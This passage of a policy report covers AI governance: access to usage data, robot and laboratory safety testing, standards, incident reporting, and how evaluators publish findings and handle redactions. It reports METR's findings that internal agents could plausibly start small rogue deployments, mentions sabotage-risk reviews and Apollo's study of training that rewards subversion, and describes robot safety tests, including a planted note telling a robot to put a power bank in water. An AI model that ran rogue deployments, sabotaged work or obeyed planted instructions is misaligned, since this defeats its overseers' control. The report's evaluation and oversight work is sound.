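Usage studies can show which harms deserve attention. If most ChatGPT use is now personal, testers who examine only office tasks will miss bad medical advice and harmful replies to people in distress. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion suggest measuring how many false claims a model makes when told to win an argument, since its audience is unlikely to notice them. A developer could also limit the length and speed of political messages. That would remove much of AI's persuasive advantage, but it would annoy users who want detailed answers and wouldn't restrict anyone who runs a model with public weights.

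How quickly AI use spreads also affects how long governments have to prepare. Changes to employment depend on what millions of people do, so bottlenecks like those in software give governments some time. They could lose that time suddenly if companies let agents approve their own work, even without a more capable model. But one skilled group can do great damage by misusing AI even if 90% of firms have never tried it, so safeguards against weapons and hacking have to work on the day a model becomes available.

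### Who may study users' conversations

Developers usually protect users' privacy by having software read the conversations and giving researchers only totals. In the OpenAI study, researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This minimum makes it hard to identify anyone, but it also hides rare harms. If a model encouraged delusions in 60 people, that group would be too small to appear. Researchers who never see a conversation also can't check whether the software sorted it correctly.

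The developer also decides which questions to ask. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post, notes that many of the OpenAI study's co-authors worked for the company, which gave them privileged access. A company has far more reason to fund a study of whether its product saves people time than one of whether it makes them lonely.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that developers' published analyses often answer the developers' own questions. Researchers can use public collections of conversations instead, but these over-represent casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, collected the data with its privacy-preserving tool, and left the groups to analyse the results independently. Outsiders can choose their questions under this arrangement, but they still need the company's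 consent and depend on its staff to collect the right data.

Outside academics also depended on the company in Meta's research on the 2020 US election. Meta let them study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what they published. But only Meta's staff could handle the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission". He judged the findings trustworthy but didn't think the arrangement should be a model for later work.

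A later dispute showed that the academics could miss changes to the platform they were studying. In one experiment, Meta replaced some users' normal feed with a chronological one, and the academics found little effect on political attitudes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that changed the normal feed. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the normal one. AI developers change their models and safeguards even more often, so researchers need a dated record of those changes along with the data.

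A law can give researchers a right to data that they would otherwise need a company's permission to use. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or endanger security, but it must propose another way to provide the information. Legislators wrote the Act for social media, online shops and search engines, so the duty to share data covers a chatbot only if regulators classify it as one of these services.

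The main argument for such a law is that it would stop companies from refusing studies because they expect embarrassing results. Researchers could also ask several developers the same question in the same form, which would show whether a pattern is common across AI systems or limited to one, such as Claude or ChatGPT. They would also keep their access after a change of management or a harsh report.

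The strongest argument against it is privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes that they wouldn't post on social media, and they didn't agree to let a university read about them. Academics can misuse data too. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica got Facebook data on up to 87 million people through a researcher's personality quiz. Developers might respond to a law by keeping fewer records, and a government could try to use the same access for surveillance. Enforcement is also slow. The European Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

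These objections apply mainly to handing over conversations. A law could instead give approved researchers the right to have their questions run on the developer's own machines and to receive totals, as in Anthropic's pilot. A regulator, rather than the company, would approve the questions. A few vetted people could check a sample of the classifications on site, under the same rules as evaluators who see customer data. Researchers still could not study the rarest harms this way. They would have to find the affected people and ask for their consent.

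## Robot and equipment makers and physical risk

When a model controls a robot, a vehicle or a laboratory machine, its mistakes can injure people who have never used it. Robot safety is an old field, and *Embodied AI* (2025) describes "embodied AI" as partly a marketing term that sets recent products apart from traditional robotics. But traditional robots mostly repeat movements that an engineer has checked, while a robot controlled by a general-purpose model works out its movements as it goes, from an instruction that perhaps nobody has tried before.

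### What changes when a model controls a machine

Robots can cause injuries, such as burns, that can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. There is also less time to catch a robot's mistakes. In tests reported in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to judge whether a single action was safe. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, so it must either wait before each action or act without the check.

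The people at risk are often bystanders. A chatbot's user has at least chosen to use it, but a warehouse worker or a child on a pavement may not know that a model controls the machine nearby, and has not agreed to take part in a test.

Safeguards that screen text can miss these dangers because the words may be harmless. "Put the cup on the coaster" is an ordinary request, but it becomes risky if a laptop lies between the two. The text also doesn't show how fast the arm will move or how hard it will press. A maker's collision avoidance can also miss dangers, because a robot can put a phone in a bowl of water without hitting anything on the way.

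In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models control of a real two-armed robot and four unsafe instructions, with 20 trials of each. Several of the team work at Robocurve, which tests AI models on robots. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll, but no model refused more than 5% of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water. This is probably because stabbing a doll resembles the violence that developers train models to refuse, while the other requests involve only household objects.

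Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of dangers with RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot. In one task, a cat jumps into the laundry basket as the robot is about to put a dumbbell there. In another, a note on the table tells the robot to put a power bank in water. Harm rates for the six models tested ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The team counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual harm, so these are not injury rates. The highest rate matches ten harmful runs out of 13, so it may come from very few trials.

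Simulation can also mislead testers. Some models worked smoothly around simulated people but became so cautious near real people that they struggled to finish the task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, found no benchmark that scores how well real robots fulfil real users' intentions over repeated sessions.

### What makers and developers need to tell each other

A robot or equipment maker knows its machine but can't predict from the motor's specifications what an AI model will make it do, so the maker and the model's developer have to share what they know.

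| Partner | What it knows or holds | What the other partner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Force, speed and stopping distance under different loads | Test the model against the machine's real limits |
| Maker | Limits in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the motors | Learn which commands the machine will block or alter |
| Maker | Failure, repair and accident records | Build tests around faults that really happen |
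| Maker | Test sites with barriers and trained staff | Try dangerous tasks away from the public |
| Developer | Known failure modes, such as misjudging what a gripper can hold | Add physical limits and warn customers |
| Developer | Planned model changes and the date an old version will disappear | Retest before robots already in use change their behaviour |
| Developer | Response times and service failures | Decide what the robot does while it waits for an answer |

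The maker has to report its own changes too. If new firmware raises a robot's top speed, the developer's old tests no longer apply.

Public warnings are a poor substitute for this exchange. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* tells people who want to test its robot models that the company has not tried them on every make of robot, and that safe use is their responsibility. It also warns that the models' ability to detect people and stop work is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". These warnings are honest, but a robot maker can't take on that responsibility without knowing when the detection fails.

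### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose that a humanoid robot weighs 60 kg, walks at 1.5 metres per second and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. Its energy of motion is

½*mv*² = ½ × 60 × 1.5² ≈ 68 joules.

If it falls, gravity releases up to

*mgh* = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules,

nearly eight times as much. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on its side is still above the floor. If it ends up 13 cm high, the fall releases about 450 joules.

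A rigid robot 1.8 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly along its height, hits the floor about 1.3 seconds after it starts to topple from a lean of five degrees. Its head lands at about 7 metres per second. Anyone beside it has little time to move, and a model that takes 20 seconds to assess an action is too slow to help.

An emergency stop that cuts the power can cause this fall. Cutting power to a fixed arm usually makes it safe because brakes lock the joints, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. A better stop would make the humanoid crouch or sit before switching off. Lowering its centre of mass to 0.4 metres would cut the energy of a fall to about 235 joules. Crouching takes time and a working controller, though, so it may be impossible if the controller has failed. The maker therefore needs a separate system for lowering the robot safely, and an area around it that people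 keep out of.

Automated vehicles have had a similar problem. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the taxi over to clear the road, which is sensible after a minor collision. The pedestrian was under the taxi, and it dragged her about six metres.

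### The state of the standards

Existing standards don't cover industrial machines that have to balance, as BSI, the British standards body, explains in a proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218, which received a major revision in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks created when a robot moves around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry. Limits on how hard an arm may press against a worker are useful for a humanoid's arms, but they don't address the risk of the humanoid falling.

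ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO, the international standards organisation, defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, and national experts were still commenting on it. It must pass a wider vote before it is published. The website Humanoid Liability expects publication in 2027. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

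Even when finished, it will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on how to install such robots for a particular job, will follow. Humanoids in shops or homes come under ISO 13482 instead, and a revision of that standard was in final draft in mid-2026. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards also overlook untrained users and a humanoid's emotional influence on people.

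The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which is legally binding, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers can certify many machines themselves, but the Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. If a humanoid robot's conventional controller performs every safety function and its model only chooses tasks, the model may not need outside assessment. This encourages makers to keep a simple, testable controller between the model and the motors, but that controller doesn't prevent the model from choosing a harmful task, such as putting a phone in water.

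### Google DeepMind and its robot-maker partners

Google DeepMind works with robot makers through its Gemini Robotics models. When it launched the first model in March 2025, it announced a partnership with Apptronik, which builds humanoid robots, and a group of trusted testers (Google DeepMind, 2025). By July 2026 its partners also included Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the newest model can control the whole body of Apptronik's Apollo 2 for tasks from walking to tying knots. A smaller model that runs on the robot itself can learn to operate a new two-armed machine in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Finding out how that machine wears out or breaks takes much longer, so the maker's records matter.

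The company measures safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which is based on industrial safety standards and reports of real injuries collected by about 100 American hospitals. Google's models turned this material into 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images with physical limits attached. In one image task, a robot that can't lift more than 20 kg has to point to the objects it can lift. Human raters supplied or checked the answers.

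The leading models of September 2025 recognised the type of danger in 92.3% of the written scenarios, on average. They did worse when they had to act on that knowledge:

- The best models judged the effect of a proposed action correctly in 74% of cases.
- In videos, accuracy at recognising danger fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.
- Models broke the stated physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of the image tasks. They had most trouble with the shape and type of the robot's gripper.
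- Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment for preventing an injury to within 0.75 seconds on average. At walking speed, that is more than a metre.

Smaller, faster models generally scored lower. This is awkward for robot makers, because a robot needs quick answers and may have to work without an internet connection. Giving the models more time to reason improved their scores but made them slower.

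A text-only test would have missed most of these weaknesses. But the models only answered questions and pointed at pictures, without moving any machine, and all of them are now more than a year old. Google also designed the test, generated the scenes with its own models and compared those models with its rivals'. But it released the benchmark publicly, so others can repeat the comparison.

The 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to real operation. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that this version tests: refusing tasks that break the robot's limits, triggering a protective stop, holding back tasks that the movement model can't do reliably, and asking a person for help when the instruction or scene is unclear. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that Google's newest reasoning model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed only when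 the area was clear. The same model had a mean error of 0.96 seconds in identifying when an event happened, such as a cup becoming full, which is accurate enough for pouring coffee slowly but not for catching a falling robot.

Google also tests its robot models in generated video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) argues that a video-generating model can support every kind of test of a robot's control system. Testers can show the robot a dangerous scene without endangering anyone. But even a convincing video doesn't show how hard a real gripper squeezes, so testers also need the maker's force measurements.

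### Project Fetch

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. None had much experience with robots. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. The Claude team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six after a hint from the organisers. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, while the other team finished some of the programming sooner.

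The Claude team nearly caused an accident. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. That works with a small robot dog, but doing the same with a 60 kg humanoid could injure the person who grabs it.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the commands. Across three trials, the model averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The model still couldn't make the robot nudge the ball back, because that takes small corrections while the ball is moving.

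Two teams on one day are far too few for a precise estimate of uplift, and all the participants were used to working with Claude. The experiments also measured speed, not safety. Even so, the second phase matters to robot makers. In 2025, the difficulty of connecting to unfamiliar hardware slowed anyone trying to control a robot with a model. If a model can now make that connection in minutes, makers can't rely on the difficulty to keep inexperienced users away from dangerous functions, and they need firmware limits that a user's program can't remove. The published design didn't involve the robot's maker in either phase, though the maker could have said which limits already existed.

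### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory uses machines to measure, mix and heat samples, often overnight with nobody present. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Their system, Coscientist, planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and wrote the commands to run them, but people still carried the sample plates between machines. It once wrote a command that the heating module didn't support, then found the right one in the maker's documentation.

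Later work was much larger. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's machines and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Their collaboration measured productivity rather than safety. Software checked that the machines could carry out each design before they ran it, but that check didn't show whether the experiment was safe.

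A laboratory robot poses different dangers from a walking robot. An enclosure protects people from its moving arm, but not from fumes or a fire if incompatible liquids mix in the waste container. During an overnight run, the robot can repeat one wrong volume across hundreds of samples before anyone arrives. Equipment makers know which errors the machine detects, what it does after a spill and which combinations have damaged it. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests models' safety reasoning and planning for laboratory work. Makers' records of such problems could make tests like this more realistic.

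Automation could also make deliberate misuse easier. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed mostly at practical laboratory work, and a machine that takes orders remotely could do some of that work for them. Laboratory operators therefore need to screen the whole procedure as well as the customer, because each step may look harmless on its own.

### Japan's robotics group

Japan's AI Safety Institute has the clearest programme on robots of any safety institute. Its robotics group includes Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and Panasonic. *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (2026), by Yoshihiro Nakabo of the national research institute that leads the group, also lists Seiko Epson. According to a presentation by AISI Japan (2025), companies take part because the safety criteria for AI robots are unclear, which makes firms hesitate to use these robots more widely.

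Besides collisions, the group's activity report, *ロボティクスSWG活動報告* (Nakabo, 2026), covers psychological harm from inappropriate remarks and social harm from guidance that leads people into danger. AISI Japan describes its method as scenario-based evaluation and is preparing a demonstration. The work is still at the planning stage and offers no findings about any robot. The tests that Britain's institute published in 2026 concern software agents, although Leet and colleagues modelled their robot testing framework partly on the institute's open-source software.

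### Certifying a robot that changes every month

A robot's certificate can go out of date as quickly as an audit of a model, because the developer of the AI model the robot uses can change it overnight. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who creates a new hazard by altering a machine in a way its maker did not plan can take on the maker's legal duties. This rule is easy to apply to a workshop that replaces a motor, but it is much less clear who has altered the robot when a developer updates a model on its own servers and the maker has only left its robots connected.

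A maker could repeat the safety tests after each update. It would need about 3,000 harmless runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes harm. Leet and colleagues tested each additional model in three to eight hours. If that time covers one of their 80-trial task sets, 3,000 runs would keep one robot busy for about 110 to 300 hours. Six robots could finish in about two days at the slower pace, so monthly retesting is practical for a large maker.

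A failure rate of one in 1,000 is far too high for a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million test runs. The maker therefore has to prevent the worst injuries by physical means, such as low weight, soft surfaces and a speed limit that no update can alter. It has to use the tests to check whether an update has made the model's judgement worse. The developer can help by keeping each model version available for a fixed period, announcing changes in advance and letting the maker return to the previous version.

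### Who reports accidents

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless the event was an accident or a crime. People trust the system partly because NASA can't fine them. American law also keeps crash investigators' reports out of civil lawsuits.

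Automated driving relies more on mandatory reporting. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, which gives the public data that companies could withhold under a voluntary scheme. But the reports don't include near misses or the total distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Tesla has also had its crash descriptions withheld as confidential business information. Mandatory reporting also needs someone with the power to check the recordings, because companies can leave out important details. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise's reports to the regulator left out the dragging, and the company later paid penalties for it.

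Neither system exists in full for robots. American employers must report a death at work within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, but the report needn't identify the AI model or its version. Hospital records like those Jindal and colleagues used describe people's injuries but not the commands that preceded them. The near-collision in Project Fetch became public only because Anthropic wrote about it.

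A useful incident report would identify the robot and the versions of its firmware and AI model, and give the last instruction, the commands that followed, and the measured speed and force. The robot maker and the AI developer would each have to supply part of this information. Their interests conflict, since the maker can blame the model and the developer can blame the hardware. The robot's operator should therefore send the first report, and both companies should have to preserve their records.

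Rival manufacturers work together on safety standards. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by the component supplier Novanta, describes meetings lasting several days in which manufacturers and safety engineers debate the wording of the draft ISO 25785-1. The Japanese group also includes competitors. Accident files are harder to share, because a rival's sales staff or an injured person's lawyer could use them against the company. Experience with driving suggests that companies will disclose the most damaging facts only when the law requires it. Experience in aviation shows that individuals will report near misses voluntarily if they are protected from punishment. A safety institute could collect both mandatory and voluntary reports, as long as it had no power to fine the people who file them.

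## Publishing findings and acting on them

Robot makers hesitate to share accident files because rivals and lawyers may read them, and AI developers have the same worry about evaluators' reports. Developers and evaluators therefore have to agree, before the work begins, on how much to publish and who decides the final text. Publishing a fault doesn't fix it, so they also need to agree on who must respond to a finding.

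### What each kind of publication lets a reader conclude

Charnock and colleagues list four options for what the public learns.

| What appears | What a reader can conclude | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Whether the developer hid a bad result |
| A notice that a review took place | The developer let someone in | What the evaluator examined and found |
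| A summary | The evaluator's main conclusion | Whether the evidence supports it |
| A detailed report | How well the evidence supports the conclusion, and what the evaluator couldn't examine | Whatever the developer removed |

Control over the text matters as much as its length. If a report needs the developer's approval, the developer can block all of it. Suppose an honest evaluator completes ten reviews, six favourable and four not (invented figures). If the developer approves the six and only one of the others, 86% of the published reports are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. The published reports then give a false picture overall, even if each one is accurate.

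Under a redaction rule, the developer can remove passages but can't stop the conclusion from appearing. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Charnock and colleagues would also give developers a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. The weakness of both proposals is that "intellectual property" can cover nearly everything a developer knows about its own models.

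### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

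METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the text, although some of METR's earlier agreements did give companies that right.

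However, each company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would then have published nothing to show that the company had taken part. A company with poor results has the most reason to leave, so readers can't tell whether the four that stayed were typical of those that started. The option to leave unnamed may still have been worth offering if some of the four would otherwise have refused to join.

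METR admits that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the project. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

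METR published the report's main conclusion even though it was unwelcome to all four companies, so the pressure did not suppress it. But these admissions make the absence of criticism of a particular company an unreliable sign that it did well. Leaving out comparisons also protects whichever company had the weakest safeguards, because customers and governments can't tell which one it was.

### The October negotiations

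In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

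Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract between a developer and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

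A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. According to Reuters, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

Developers have some reason to want control over reports, which could reveal a training method to rivals or an unrepaired fault to attackers. But they can prevent both without controlling the whole report, by redacting the training method permanently and the fault until they have repaired it. Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports because an inexperienced evaluator might reveal a secret by mistake. A right to redact would prevent that too, without letting Anthropic block an unfavourable conclusion.

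Evaluators reply that trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. One example is the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly reveals less of its reasoning. In such cases, no rule can both fully protect the secret and fully inform the public. The parties have to decide which matters more, and the developer shouldn't make that decision alone.

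### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November

The overlap affected METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and used about 11 weeks of internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

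The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and some of the estimates came from informal polls.

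Outsiders can't reproduce the main result because the evidence for continuing acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no other change in the rate of progress. METR also reported no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so readers can't check this conclusion.

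In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR objected to this claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than its evidence supported.

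According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic appeared, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

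Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what is accelerating Anthropic's AI development would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk that worries METR. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

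McCandlish's argument is strong for the causes of the acceleration, because a rival could copy a successful technique. It is weaker for the size of the acceleration, which gives rivals nothing to copy, although it might show them that an approach is worth the money. KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a financial interest in what the report revealed. That interest could have favored either disclosing or withholding evidence of faster progress, which might attract investors as easily as it alarms regulators.

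### When the evidence comes from staff

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a separate rule for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's team. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation* or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

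Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in October. Apollo could check the monitor's records for the gap and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm the engineer's account, correct it, or refuse to give an attestation, in which case Apollo could report the refusal.

The rule has some advantages. An employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an official statement, unlike a private remark, commits the company. A false attestation could also expose it to legal trouble. But the request may reveal the source, especially if only three or four people knew about the monitor. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over outside contacts, an engineer might reasonably prefer to say nothing. METR's proposal of 14 October, which Reuters describes,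 would let evaluators interview staff privately. This would protect the source better, as long as the evaluator then looked for records to support the account.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

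### How to tell a protective redaction from a convenient one

Readers can often learn something about a redaction from the text around it. A protective redaction usually comes with a specific reason, such as an unrepaired fault, and tends to remove details of how something works but leave in the result. If a company removes a failure rate but leaves in a full description of the test, it probably isn't protecting the method.

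Readers can also check what the evaluator says about its redactions. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR can set those redactions aside. In the November assessment, however, METR said that most of its best evidence was missing, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

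Such a table would be more useful if it also showed whether each item was favourable or unfavourable. Suppose an evaluator has 20 items of each kind, and the developer redacts 3 of the favourable ones and 15 of the unfavourable ones (invented figures). If the developer had chosen 18 items at random, the chance of removing 15 or more unfavourable ones would be only about one in 6,000. The pattern would be suspicious but wouldn't prove bad faith, because alarming evidence may also be more sensitive. For example, the techniques that speed up Anthropic's research are both a reason for concern and a commercial secret.

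It also helps if an independent reviewer reads both the redacted and unredacted versions, because they can say whether the public text gives a misleading impression. Anthropic shared both drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also gave METR the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) summarised the redactions for the public version.

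But a company can keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything, so the number of redactions doesn't show how much was withheld. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, although the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

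By these tests, Anthropic's redactions in November look as if they were made more for protection than for the company's convenience. Anthropic gave a reason for them, let METR say how much was missing and allowed several unwelcome conclusions to appear. The tests can't show whether it removed more than it needed to. Someone other than Anthropic and METR, such as a safety institute, would have to read the full version to settle that.

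### Reporting a test in enough detail

An unredacted report can also omit information because nobody thought to include it. A score of 45% on a biology test means little without the number of questions, the model version and human experts' scores. STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about such tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and at first limited the standard to chemical and biological benchmarks.

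The standard covers six subjects:

- *Threat relevance*: which dangerous ability the test measures, and what score would cause concern.
- *Test construction and scoring*: the number and type of questions, an example, and how the graders marked the answers.
- *Elicitation*: which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, tools and prompts.
- *Model performance*: the scores, with a measure of their uncertainty.
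- *Baseline performance*: how people or other systems did on the same test.
- *Interpretation*: what the developer concluded from the results, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

Suppose a developer reports that its model got 45 of 100 questions right while experts averaged 40. If the testers used the ordinary version and it refused 30 questions, the score reflects the refusals more than what the model knows. STREAM's entry on elicitation would reveal this. Its entry on threat relevance would discourage a developer from deciding, after seeing the score, that only a score of 60 would be alarming.

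A standard like this lets readers compare reports and notice what is missing, but a developer could fill in every entry for a test that measures the wrong thing. Some entries also conflict with secrecy, since publishing an example question may be harmless for a general biology test but dangerous for a test on making a virus. Evaluators can publish a harmless question of similar difficulty instead.

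STREAM's first version doesn't cover trials with human participants or assessments of a company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues want each report on an embedded assessment to give the scope, the findings with their evidence, the limits and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

### How companies respond to findings

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study of whether companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as safety hazards under developers' own safety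 frameworks.

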